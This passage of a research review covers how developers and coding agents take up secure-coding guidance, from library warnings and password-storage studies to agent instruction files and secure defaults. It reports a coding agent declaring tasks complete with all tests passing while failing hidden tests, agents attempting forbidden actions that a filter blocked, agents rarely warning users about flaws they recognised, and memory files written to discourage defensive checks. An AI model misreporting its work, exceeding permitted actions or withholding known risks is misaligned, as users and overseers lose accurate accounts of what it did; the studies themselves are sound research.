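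Missing functions caused many of the remaining failures. Neither Keyczar nor PyNaCl had a function for storing a key in encrypted form, so developers had to build one from other parts, and PyNaCl users often did this insecurely. With cryptography.io, the simple layer covered encryption with a single shared key, but tasks with a public and a private key required a lower layer that its makers named "hazmat". On those tasks, the library's advantage over PyCrypto almost disappeared, as the odds ratio fell from 19 to about 1.5. Only 22% of the solutions for checking a server's certificate worked, and none of them was secure.

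An agent framework could easily repeat this mistake. If it has a simple function for running a quarantined model on the text of an email but none for attachments, a developer who needs to process attachments will have to write that code themselves, and may well pass the attachments to the privileged model.

In 78 of the 396 working solutions (20%), participants also believed their code was secure when it was not. The researchers found no library that clearly reduced this false confidence.

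*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied programming interfaces with blindspots, which are features that can lead developers to introduce vulnerabilities without realising it. An earlier experiment had tested 109 developers on 24 Java interfaces, and this study repeated it with 129 new developers and 22 Python interfaces. In both languages, developers were worse at reasoning correctly about interfaces with blindspots, and the effect was larger in Python. Experience with a language didn't predict security in this study, which suggests that it doesn't protect developers from confusing interfaces.

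### Warnings beside the code

Warnings can reach developers who have already found or written unsafe code. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, added warnings to Stack Overflow. A neural network classified the encryption examples on the site as secure or insecure. For 99% of the insecure examples, the researchers found a secure one on the site that served the same purpose.

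The modified site put a warning on each insecure example, linked to safer ones, and displayed a reminder whenever someone copied insecure code. The full design also moved secure posts up the search results. To test the warnings, links and reminders, the researchers gave 27 participants, mostly students, an hour to complete five encryption and connection tasks. Sixteen used the modified site and eleven used the ordinary one.

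Overall, the odds of a secure solution were about 3.7 times as high with the modified site, but the benefit varied a lot by task. For creating an encryption key, 85% of solutions were secure with the changes and 40% without. For making the app accept only the right server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. The difference was small for choosing a cipher, where more than 80% of each group succeeded.

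The evidence for those two large gains is weaker than the paper suggests. Fischer and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for each, meaning chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. But the groups were small. The 85% and 40% can represent at most 11 of 13 solutions and 4 of 10, and a standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. The same calculation for certificates gives about 0.04. The results still favour the warnings, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

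Participants ignored some of the warnings. In the task of choosing a secure version of the connection protocol, every insecure solution in the group with warnings came from code clearly marked as insecure. In another task, four people copied code that the system had wrongly recommended as safe, and others combined pieces of several safe examples into something unsafe. Participants clicked the links to better examples only 22 times in total. The reminder at the moment of copying seems to have helped most. Both groups copied insecure code at a similar rate, but participants who got a reminder were more likely to discard it before pasting.

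A library can issue the warning itself, which works wherever the code came from. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto to print a message when a program used a weak cipher. The message included the line of code, the risk, a secure replacement and instructions for turning the warning off. The study used two of the tasks from the library experiment and had 53 participants, who averaged nearly 16 years of development experience.

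Developers ended up with secure code in 8 of the 11 cases (73%) where the warning appeared. Among developers using the ordinary library, only 1 of the 22 cases (5%) that would have triggered a warning ended in secure code.

More people dropped out of the group with the modified library (90 of 115) than out of the other group (34 of 62), which could bias the comparison. But only five of the 90 had seen a warning before they left. Even if all five had ignored it, the success rate would still have been about 50%, far above 5%.

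Two developers ignored the warning, and a third tried to suppress it. Two others accepted the advice but seem to have had trouble running the suggested code, so they used a different secure setting. The modified library also missed half of the 22 insecure cases in its group, because the researchers had not written warnings for mistakes such as a predictable starting value. Across all solutions, 51% were secure with the modified library and 27% without it, a smaller gain than the 73% suggests.

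Each participant saw the warning at most a few times. Developers who see one every day may learn to ignore it, just as users of coding agents may click through approval prompts. Gorski and colleagues leave this question to a longer field study.

### Asking for security

All of these aids depend on developers trying to make their code secure, and many don't try unless asked. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues had 20 computer science students write the registration page for a university social network, and explicitly told half of them to store passwords securely. A follow-up brought the total to 40 students.

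In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, 12 of the 20 students asked to store passwords securely used some protection, compared with none of the 20 who were not asked. The gap came mostly from whether students tried, since 14 of those asked attempted a secure solution and 2 of the others did.

Many students said afterwards that they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested this claim with 43 freelancers, hired for a similar job by researchers posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. The researchers excluded one freelancer who suspected a study. Among the rest, 13 of the 21 who were asked for secure storage delivered it in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked. Freelancers who weren't asked therefore did only a little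 better than students who weren't asked, and several freelancers said the client should have included security in the requirements.

The request raised the number of attempts more than their quality. Naiakshina and colleagues counted any hashing as secure, including MD5, an outdated function that attackers can compute very quickly. They also scored each solution out of 7, with 6 roughly matching industry practice. By that stricter standard, only 5 of the 21 freelancers who were asked succeeded at first, against 2 of the 21 who weren't. Some of the others used Base64, which doesn't protect passwords because anyone can reverse the encoding.

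When a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers sent a short message asking whether the passwords could also be stored securely. Of the 18 who received it, 12 switched to hashing. One said it was "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes. Another asked for €20 more. Security also seemed to affect the price of the job. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the version that asked for security, compared with 12 of 18 for the version that didn't.

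An indirect request seems much weaker. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers who had to write a specification before coding stored passwords only slightly more securely than the others. The reported rank correlation was 0.21, which means a randomly chosen developer from the specification group would score better than one from the other group about 60% of the time, leaving ties aside. Only 38% of all participants remembered to hash passwords, and 14% to salt them.

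A precise request would probably work better than a general one, although these experiments didn't compare the two. A developer told to "make the email assistant secure" has to decide what that means, and some of the freelancers who chose Base64 thought they had complied. A reviewer can check a specific requirement such as "No text from an email may enter the context of the model that can send mail."

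### Comparing the effects

| Change | Result | Solutions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation instead of Stack Overflow | 86% secure, against 51% | Android solutions that worked |
| Simpler library instead of PyCrypto | Odds of security 11 to 25 times as high | Shared-key encryption solutions that worked |
| Warnings and reminders on Stack Overflow | Odds of security about 3.7 times as high | Solutions to five encryption and connection tasks |
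| Warning from the library | 73% secure, against 5% | Cases that triggered a warning, or would have |
| Explicit request | 62% secure, against 19% | Freelancers' first submissions |

These figures can't be ranked against each other. The library warning looks strongest, with an odds ratio of 56, but there were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 600. That ratio also excludes mistakes the library didn't detect. The figure for explicit requests counts MD5 as secure, although MD5 would have failed the stricter checks in the library experiments. Participants in the experiments on simpler libraries and on the library's own warning already knew that the app's users were in danger, so those two results show how much the tools help developers who already care about security.

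Requests and tools also address different failures, so they should work best together. In the student password studies, half of the participants used Spring, a framework with ready-made password storage, and half had to build it in plain Java. Nobody in either half stored passwords securely without being asked. But among those who added some protection, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while the scores in plain Java ranged from 2 to 6. The request got students to try, and the framework largely determined how well they did. (A secure default would go further, because it protects users even if nobody asks.)

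### Developers with AI assistants

Many developers now ask an AI assistant instead of searching Stack Overflow. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password studies to see whether the older results still hold. They tested 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024, divided into four groups. One group got no special instructions, one was told to use an AI tool, one was told to store passwords securely, and one was told to do both. All participants were allowed to use an AI assistant of their choice.

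Asking freelancers for security still significantly improved their security scores, and adding the instruction to use AI did not weaken the effect. The student groups were tiny but followed a similar pattern. Four of the five students given both instructions submitted working code that hashed passwords, compared with two of the five told only to use AI, one of the six asked only for security, and none of the five given neither instruction.

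More freelancers may protect passwords now than before. After any follow-up requests, 69 of the 80 freelancers (86%) hashed them, compared with 29 of 43 (67%) in the 2019 study. The two studies recruited from different websites and gave different instructions, so AI assistance may not be the reason. Eight people in each study still used Base64.

Developers can ignore advice from an assistant as easily as a warning on a website. When one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, the answer recommended BCrypt, a function designed for storing them. The student adopted every suggestion except that one. In the interview, the student said they would have stored the password securely if the task had been for a company. The freelancer study had tested this same excuse.

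Secure examples that don't run remain a problem too. ChatGPT recommended BCrypt to two students who had been asked for security, but BCrypt required an extra library. One student preferred to avoid external libraries, and the other couldn't get the import to work. Both asked for an alternative and received code that applied SHA-256 just once. SHA-256 is a fast general-purpose function, which lets a thief test guesses quickly. One of the two versions also had no salt and scored 2 out of 7. Coding agents that install libraries themselves may remove this obstacle, but developers could still swap an agent pattern for a less secure one if it depends on an awkward component.

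The only student with a full score combined several sources. The student read OWASP's cheat sheet on password storage, which recommends a function called Argon2id but had no code to copy, then looked at a Stack Overflow discussion, asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id", and pasted the result. The student took the design decision from the cheat sheet and the code from the assistant, so written guidance can still be useful to developers who no longer copy from it. But this student was already looking for information about hashing and salting without having been asked to, and most of the others in the groups without a security request never looked.

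Yardim and colleagues tested only password storage, so their results don't show whether simpler interfaces and library warnings help as much when an assistant writes the code. Simpler interfaces may help less if the assistant makes the difficult choices correctly, though the SHA-256 examples show that it doesn't always. Warnings on Stack Overflow will reach fewer people as developers move elsewhere. Most of the students who secured their passwords got the code from ChatGPT or Copilot. A library's warning still appears when the program runs, whether a person or an assistant wrote the faulty line.

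## Giving the catalog to a coding agent

Coding agents now write the first draft of a lot of software, so the reader of a security catalog is often a model. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September.

Coding agents seem to remove the first obstacle to uptake, which is that few developers open a catalog. Any developer can paste one into an instruction file, which the agent then loads at the start of every session. It is less clear whether the agent writes safer code as a result.

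### Six levels of guidance

Guo and colleagues tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, on short Python tasks from a benchmark called SeCodePLT. Each task targets one type of weakness and has functional tests, which check that the code works, and security tests, which attack it. A run counted as vulnerable if the code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. All three agents ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6, so the results cover only one model.

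The researchers first tested whether agents learn from their own mistakes. They built 14 sequences of tasks, each beginning with a task for which all three agents had written working but insecure code. The agent saw the failing security tests and tried to fix its code, succeeding 85.7% of the time. In a new session, it then received two more tasks with the same type of weakness. Its code was vulnerable in 26.7% of these runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first task. Agents that continued in the same session did better only on a variant of the problem they had just fixed, where the rate of vulnerable code fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. They did not improve on a different problem with the same weakness.

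None of the agents saved the lesson for later sessions without being asked. When the researchers asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases, but nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to the functions or fields of the original task. The notes helped on variants of that task but had no clear effect on other problems. A project therefore can't count on its agents to build a useful catalog by themselves.

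The researchers then gave the agent written guidance in its prompt, at six levels of detail, but no earlier mistake to learn from.

| Guidance | Vulnerable runs | Relative reduction | Statistically clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | | |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% | 8% | No |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% | 12% | No |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% | 15% | No |
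| Relevant principle restated for the class of code | 16.7% | 39% | Yes |
| Guidance written for the task | 6.9% | 75% | Yes |
| Description of the benchmark's own fix | 8.1% | 71% | Yes |

A reduction is statistically clear here if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The percentages are consistent with about 360 runs at each level, of which 99 were vulnerable with no guidance, 84 with the relevant principles, and 60 with the restated ones. Runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty across the 14 sequences, which makes the intervals wide. The OWASP principles could easily have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. The significance tests compare each level only with the no-guidance level, so the 6.6-point gap between the relevant principles and their restated versions is suggestive but not established.

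The 27.5% is not a typical rate of vulnerable code, since the researchers chose starting tasks that the agents failed most often.

The agents did hardly any better with relevant principles that the researchers selected by hand than with all 218, so their problem was not finding the right entry, which human designers struggle to do. Gaps in OWASP's list explain only some of the failures, because for 19 of the 27 later tasks the list had a principle that directly addressed the vulnerability.

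Describing where a principle applies and what the code must do there seems to have helped. For example, a general principle might be to validate all input. A version for code that builds file paths from user input might be that the program must work out where each path leads and check that this is inside the permitted folder. Anthropic's Git server lacked this check until December 2025. Guidance written for a single task worked even better, but a catalog can't offer it because the writer has to know the vulnerability in advance.

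### How PRECEPT revises principles

The PRECEPT system does this restating automatically, based on an agent's own failures. It starts from a library of principles copied word for word from OWASP and from guides to particular programming languages. Most are general statements. PRECEPT can add the situation in which a principle applies, the check that must hold there, and the behaviour that the code must still allow.

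The last of these matters because code that refuses all input is hard to attack but useless. In an early trial, the researchers started from a model-written library, and the agent did worse than with no guidance because it learned to reject valid input.

Each round of revision has four steps:

1. The agent attempts all the training tasks with the current library.
2. Separate copies of the same model examine the failures and attribute each one to a principle that was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict.
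3. They draft a revision that fits the cause. A missing principle calls for a new entry, for instance, while an unread one may need a better description in the index. The revision may not mention names or details from the training tasks.
4. The agent runs the tasks again with the old and new versions. PRECEPT keeps the revision only if the results improve and the share of working code does not fall clearly more than three percentage points below that of an agent without a library.

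One of the principles concerned redirects, in which a website sends a visitor to another address. With the original wording, the agent wrote code that redirected visitors to any address, so a scammer could use a link to a trusted site to lead people to a fake one. With a later version, the agent added a check, but it accepted `//evil.com`, which browsers treat as a different website. The agent had misapplied the principle, and the remedy was to make the wording of the check more precise.

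The researchers tested the finished libraries on 129 tasks from problem families that PRECEPT had not used for training or selection. The table shows how often the agents wrote code that both worked and was secure.

| Agent | No guidance | Published principles | PRECEPT's revised principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 41.7% | 42.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Code | 36.9% | 41.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen Code | 36.9% | 40.7% | 47.8% |

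The revised principles produced statistically clear gains for all three agents, while the published ones did so for none. Among programs that worked, the share that were secure rose from about 80% to between 97.1% and 98.5%. About half of all runs, with or without PRECEPT, produced code that did not work, and these percentages exclude them. For Codex, the share of all runs that produced working but insecure code fell from 9.6% to 0.8%.

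PRECEPT also helped on the 14 sequences. With PRECEPT, 11.5% of later runs were vulnerable, which is 58% below the rate without guidance and lower than the 16.7% with principles that the researchers had restated by hand.

A precise principle can still cause errors in tasks unlike the ones it was learned from. PRECEPT learned one principle, to fill in text templates with a particular Python function, from tasks about leaking sensitive information. Some unrelated tasks used templates with double braces, which that function treats differently, so following the principle produced the wrong output. Runs in which Codex opened this principle failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for other runs.

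Building each library took between 35,600 and 46,400 runs of the agent, and an agent that uses one reads about twice as much text per task. But a catalog's publisher might need to build a library only once, because the libraries also worked for the other agents. A library from Qwen3.6 raised the share of working code that was secure from 81.9% to 97.3% on another company's model, Mistral Medium 3.5. The libraries transferred less well to other programming languages. Agents with a library that PRECEPT had built from Python tasks wrote less working code in C, C++ and JavaScript.

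### From short tasks to real projects

PRECEPT showed no benefit when Codex had to add features to existing projects. Guo and colleagues used 48 test tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark built from real Python projects and their past security fixes. Without guidance, 13.5% of the working code was secure, compared with 10.5% with the published principles and about 13% with PRECEPT's libraries. The experiment could detect only large differences.

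One reason is that a secure change often depends on how the project works. In the template engine Jinja, Codex correctly followed a principle about making attribute values safe before putting them into a web page, but the vulnerability was in the attributes' names. Such lessons are also hard to learn from other projects. On these tasks, 98% of the security problems that PRECEPT identified concerned only one task each, compared with 70% on the short tasks.

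The agent may also have seen too little of the guidance while it was writing code. The median number of tool calls rose from 9 on a short task to 108 on a SusVibes task, and the library's share of the text the agent read fell from 5.6% to 0.11%. The researchers looked closely at 30 tasks on which Codex had written working but insecure code. It never opened a principle on ten of them, and it returned to one after its first edit on only four. Showing the agent the relevant principle at each edit might help, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

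Applying an agent safety pattern is more like a SusVibes task than one of the short ones. A developer who adds the Dual LLM pattern to an existing email assistant has to change how several parts of the program pass data to each other, and the right change depends on the program.

Revising an agent's instructions based on its failures has also helped with another task, finding vulnerabilities in real code. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 public security skills on 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, using Claude Code with four different models. The agent identified the right function, the faulty statement and the type of vulnerability in only 11.1% of the 14,800 runs.

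The researchers then revised the five best skills using vulnerabilities those skills had missed. On 100 new vulnerabilities, the share of fully correct runs rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. This is a large relative gain, but nearly nine in ten runs were still not fully correct.

Skills, like security patterns before them, seem to present the same idea under many names. Xue and colleagues found 7,476 public skills for detecting vulnerabilities. They examined the procedures of 400 that suited the Linux kernel and consolidated them into 50 groups.

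### Agents copy the code around them

An agent working in an existing project also reads that project's code, which may contradict the catalog. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents wrote the server side of a web application in a folder next to up to five finished applications. The new application did not depend on the others. Insecure neighbouring applications still lowered the share of working, secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4, a difference of 7.8 points.

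The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of security-critical code, described what it should do, and had the agent write it again. Each pair used two versions of the project, and similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safeguard in only one of them. In one pair, for example, the missing code needed a check that a value stays within permitted limits. GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar file and included the check only when that file had it.

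Across five models, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate of secure code fell from 91% to 42%. Without a neutral version, it's unclear how much of the gap comes from bad examples hurting and how much from good examples helping. The functional check was also lenient, since the code only had to build.

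Instructions changed the gap but did not close it. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened it to between 39 and 55 points. With either a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code or a general request to follow security best practices, the gap was between 11 and 32 points.

The general request substantially raised the share of secure web applications for all three models in the first experiment, a better result than the one-line reminder achieved in Guo and colleagues' study. This may be because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are stronger models than Qwen3.6 and can act on a less detailed reminder, though the tasks were also quite different. A developer who uses a leading model may therefore get more from a short reminder than the Qwen results suggest.

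The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the vulnerable code they had just written, they identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. Yet few of their final messages warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

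A working example in the project may therefore do more than a page of text to get a coding agent to follow a pattern. If an email assistant already has a feature that passes labels from the quarantined model to the privileged one, an agent adding a second feature can copy it. If the first feature passes plain text, the agent may copy that instead of following the instruction file. A team that wants to introduce a pattern should probably fix the old code before giving an agent new work.

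### What developers write in instruction files

Most instruction files have little or nothing about security. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Security appeared in 14.8% of the sample, testing instructions in 75.9%, and details of how to write the code, including its style, in 70.8%. If a project is insecure, an instruction to match its style may lead an agent to copy its flaws.

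*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 instruction files for the code editor Cursor. In a sample of 65 files, including some in a newer format, about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. (The figure may be nearer 3.5%, because the paper gives two different values for access control, which is part of the total.) This is compatible with the 14.8%, which is a share of files, because a long file with one line about security counts fully towards that figure but adds little to the share of instructions.

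Some of the security instructions were specific, such as using prepared statements in the web framework Laravel to prevent SQL injection. Others amounted to "Security best practices are followed", which gives the agent nothing to check. A few were themselves risky. According to one file, the secret key for signing login tokens defaults to "banana" if nobody provides one.

Developers had never changed 67.3% of the 12,110 files after creating them. Most of these projects are small and have a single contributor, so larger teams may maintain their files better. By contrast, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied projects with at least five stars on GitHub, where developers had changed between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent.

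Counting instruction files accurately requires opening them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) began with 487 repositories that seemed to have Cursor rules and kept 401. Some of the excluded repositories had only templates or unrelated files with the same extension.

### Tests of whole instruction files

Real instruction files mix many kinds of advice, and their overall effect can be small. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested typical files, with style guides and notes on architecture, in three Python projects. The files did not measurably improve the correctness of the agents' code, though the study could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the information reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite, so a file can change how an agent works without a measurable gain in correctness.

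A security rules file can also make results worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (which ran on a DeepSeek model). Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment, which prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The agents worked on up to 20 small projects with the rules file, a neutral file of similar length, or no file.

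The test could not show whether the rules prevent security flaws, because the agents' code had none of the kinds it checked for. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the code, but all were false alarms. However, the code passed only 90.9% of the hidden functional tests with the rules, down from 98.2% without a file.

Almost all of that drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents moved by less than 2.5 points. One rule required a special key on any request that a program might send twice, such as a payment, so that the second copy would have no effect. Another required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI applied the first rule to requests that the task had not mentioned, and its code then rejected requests from the hidden tests, which didn't include a key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, it reported that the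 task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

Codex CLI's reading was defensible, because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Catalog writers could reduce this risk by stating what a rule does not cover, as PRECEPT does with behaviour that must remain allowed. They should also test each entry on several agents, since three of the four had no trouble with this one.

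Dhuri also tested whether the file kept agents from taking forbidden actions. Agents attempted one in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and a separate software filter blocked every attempt. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. An error in the experiment's script also left the filter on in most of these runs, so the test can't show what the file would have achieved alone. The agents' permission prompts were off throughout.

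In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off, where security hints sometimes lead a model to focus on security over working code. They trained a model to plan for security risks and write security tests, which raised its share of working, secure code on a web application benchmark by 6.9 percentage points. Catalog authors usually can't retrain a model, but they could publish tasks and tests for companies that do.

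If good advice in an instruction file has a limited effect, bad advice might too. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote files that discouraged defensive checks and presented leaving them out as sound engineering. They tested Claude Code with one model and OpenCode with two on 36 C and C++ tasks. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons between code written with and without the file, only one version was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written without the file.

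Each agent attempted each task only once per file, so random variation could hide a real effect. The result doesn't show that such files are harmless, and a team should review changes to an instruction file as carefully as changes to code. The team can't rely on the agent to point out a suspicious file. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages, but OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read.

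### Rules with and without a built-in control

A developer who writes a security rule in an instruction file gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. Claude Code has built-in controls, such as permission rules that can block a command or make the agent ask first. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules these controls could enforce without extra code.

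| Written rule | Matching built-in control |
|---|---|
| Never run `npm publish` | Yes. A permission rule can block the command |
| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | No. Blocking the command would also stop legitimate releases |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes. A permission rule can make the agent ask first |
| Never commit secrets | No. A permission rule can't tell whether a file contains a secret |

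The command `npm publish` uploads a package of code for other people to install. Software can recognise the command without any other context, so a rule restricting it is easy to enforce. Enforcing "never commit secrets" is harder, although both rules look equally firm in the instruction file. It requires an additional tool, such as a secret scanner, to read the files and decide what counts as a secret.

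Yan's software picked out 4,661 lines and sentences with words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180. Under the strictest standard, a control matches a rule only if it covers the whole rule, including any conditions. By that standard, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The share was 14.3% under one practitioner's looser reading and 16.6% under the model's labels. The estimates therefore differ mainly because they define a match differently.

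The keyword search also missed about a third of the security rules in the 50 files that a practitioner read in full, and the missed rules may differ from those it found. Yan did not check whether projects had turned on the matching controls or had other protections, such as a scanner, so the matches do not show which rules had protection in practice.

A catalog can close part of this gap if its entries include a way to enforce each rule. An entry that forbids a command can include the permission setting that blocks it, and an entry about secrets can recommend a scanner. Permission rules match things like commands, file paths and web domains, so they can't express the Dual LLM pattern's requirement that no text from an email reaches the privileged model. The entry for that pattern needs a test that the coding agent has to run after each change, such as the search for an unusual word planted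 in an email.

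## Defaults and libraries that make the unsafe choice difficult

A rule in an instruction file protects a project only if the coding agent reads it and keeps applying it correctly. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by building on software that already contains the protection. If a web framework hashes every password before saving it, a developer who has never heard of hashing still gets hashed passwords. The developer doesn't have to know, choose or implement the pattern, so a secure default removes three of the five steps in the uptake chain. It can also make the protection last longer, because the framework's maintainers can fix a weakness once for every project that updates.

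The protection has to be on by default. The Spring framework's ready-made password storage was not on by default, and nobody in the student studies used it unprompted.

### Defaults, strict interfaces and safe languages

Software can make an unsafe choice slightly inconvenient or almost impossible.

| Protection | Example | What a developer has to do to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A default that can be switched off | Android blocks unencrypted connections | Change a line in a settings file |
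| An interface that rejects unsafe use | A database function refuses queries made from ordinary text | Find or build a way around the interface |
| A language or framework that rules out a class of error | Rust refuses to compile code that could use memory the program has already released | Write the code in a specially marked block, or in another language |

Google uses the database function in practice, and *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) describes how it prevents SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by joining the text `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name =` to whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query and perhaps see everybody's orders. The usual guidance is to pass the name to the database separately, marked as data, but a developer has to remember to do this every time.

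Google's function accepts only a type called `TrustedSqlString`. Developers can build one from text written in the program itself or from other trusted sources, such as configuration files, but not from arbitrary text. A program that joins the visitor's name to the query therefore doesn't compile, so the developer has to pass the name separately, even if they don't know why. Wang, Bangert and Kern call this approach API hardening in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*.

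Kern argues for this approach because guidance is often correct but still too hard to apply everywhere. He gives the example of a developer who fixes a memory leak in a large C++ program by freeing memory that seems to be no longer in use. Another part of the program, which the developer has never read, uses that memory later. The developer could know the relevant rule, "Do not access freed memory", by heart and still cause the error.

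### Script injection at Google

Content Security Policy is supposed to contain cross-site scripting once a malicious script is already in a page. Google's web frameworks are designed to keep the script out. Their templates automatically convert text from users into a form that is harmless where it appears, and the functions that put content into a page accept only types such as `SafeHtml`, which the approved tools produce.

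Ten years earlier, according to Kern, Google typically found tens of these vulnerabilities a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. By 2024 the number across all applications built on the frameworks was in the low single digits. No one had ever reported one in the web version of Google Photos. SQL injection had almost disappeared from Google's own code. A small team of security engineers maintains the web libraries and checks for many thousands of developers.

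These figures are approximate and come from an engineer on the team responsible, and Kern doesn't report a matching count for applications outside the frameworks. Some older components are also exempt from the rules. Still, the drop is so large that ordinary explanations, such as testers looking less hard, could account for only a small part of it. The contrast with Content Security Policy also suggests that the frameworks helped, since nearly all the policies that sites wrote for themselves had a flaw.

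Unlike the publisher of a pattern catalog, Google controls the build tools as well as the libraries, so it can refuse to build a program that bypasses `SafeHtml`. An outside framework can offer the same type, but developers can choose a different one.

### Android and memory safety

A memory safety vulnerability lets a program read or change memory that it shouldn't touch, such as data beyond the end of a list. C and C++ rely on developers to avoid these errors, while languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all of them. Around 2019, Android's developers began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code, but they left most of the old code in place.

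Memory safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The number of memory safety vulnerabilities has also dropped, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share is not falling only because other kinds of vulnerability have become more common. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 up to September.

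It may seem odd that the number fell so far while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. Google models this as exponential decay. If the average vulnerability survives for λ years, the density of vulnerabilities in code that is *t* years old is

density(*t*) = density(0) × e^(−*t*/λ)

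Google's simulation uses an average vulnerability lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years. At that rate, half of the vulnerabilities are gone after about 1.7 years, and five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer per line than new code. Lifetimes from an outside study give a ratio of 3.4, or a λ of about 4.1 years. Either way, a team that stops writing unsafe code removes the main source of vulnerabilities without rewriting everything.

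Vander Stoep also reports that Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one potential memory safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code. One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 5.6 cases, would be 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A bigger caveat is that people have had many more years to find errors in the older code.

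The one vulnerability was an error in unsafe Rust that wrote past the end of a block of memory. Developers need code marked `unsafe` for tasks such as controlling hardware, but the compiler can't check everything in it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Developers caught the error before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, which puts protected gaps around large blocks, would have made it unexploitable anyway.

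Rust also seems to have saved time. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers later had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But teams don't choose a language at random, and a new, self-contained component in Rust is probably easier to review than a change to an old C++ program. The evidence that Rust saves developers time is much weaker than the evidence that it is safer.

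### Before-and-after evidence from one company

Google compares its own products in different years, and more changed between those years than the framework or language. In a randomised trial, some teams would get the safer framework or language and others would not, and the two groups would differ only by chance in everything else. In Google's comparison, Android's old code got older, and vulnerabilities in it would have become rarer even without a new language. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during the same period, and says this may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. Outside researchers may also have changed what they look for.

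Public accounts of this kind are also mostly success stories, because a company whose new framework made no difference is unlikely to publish a post about it.

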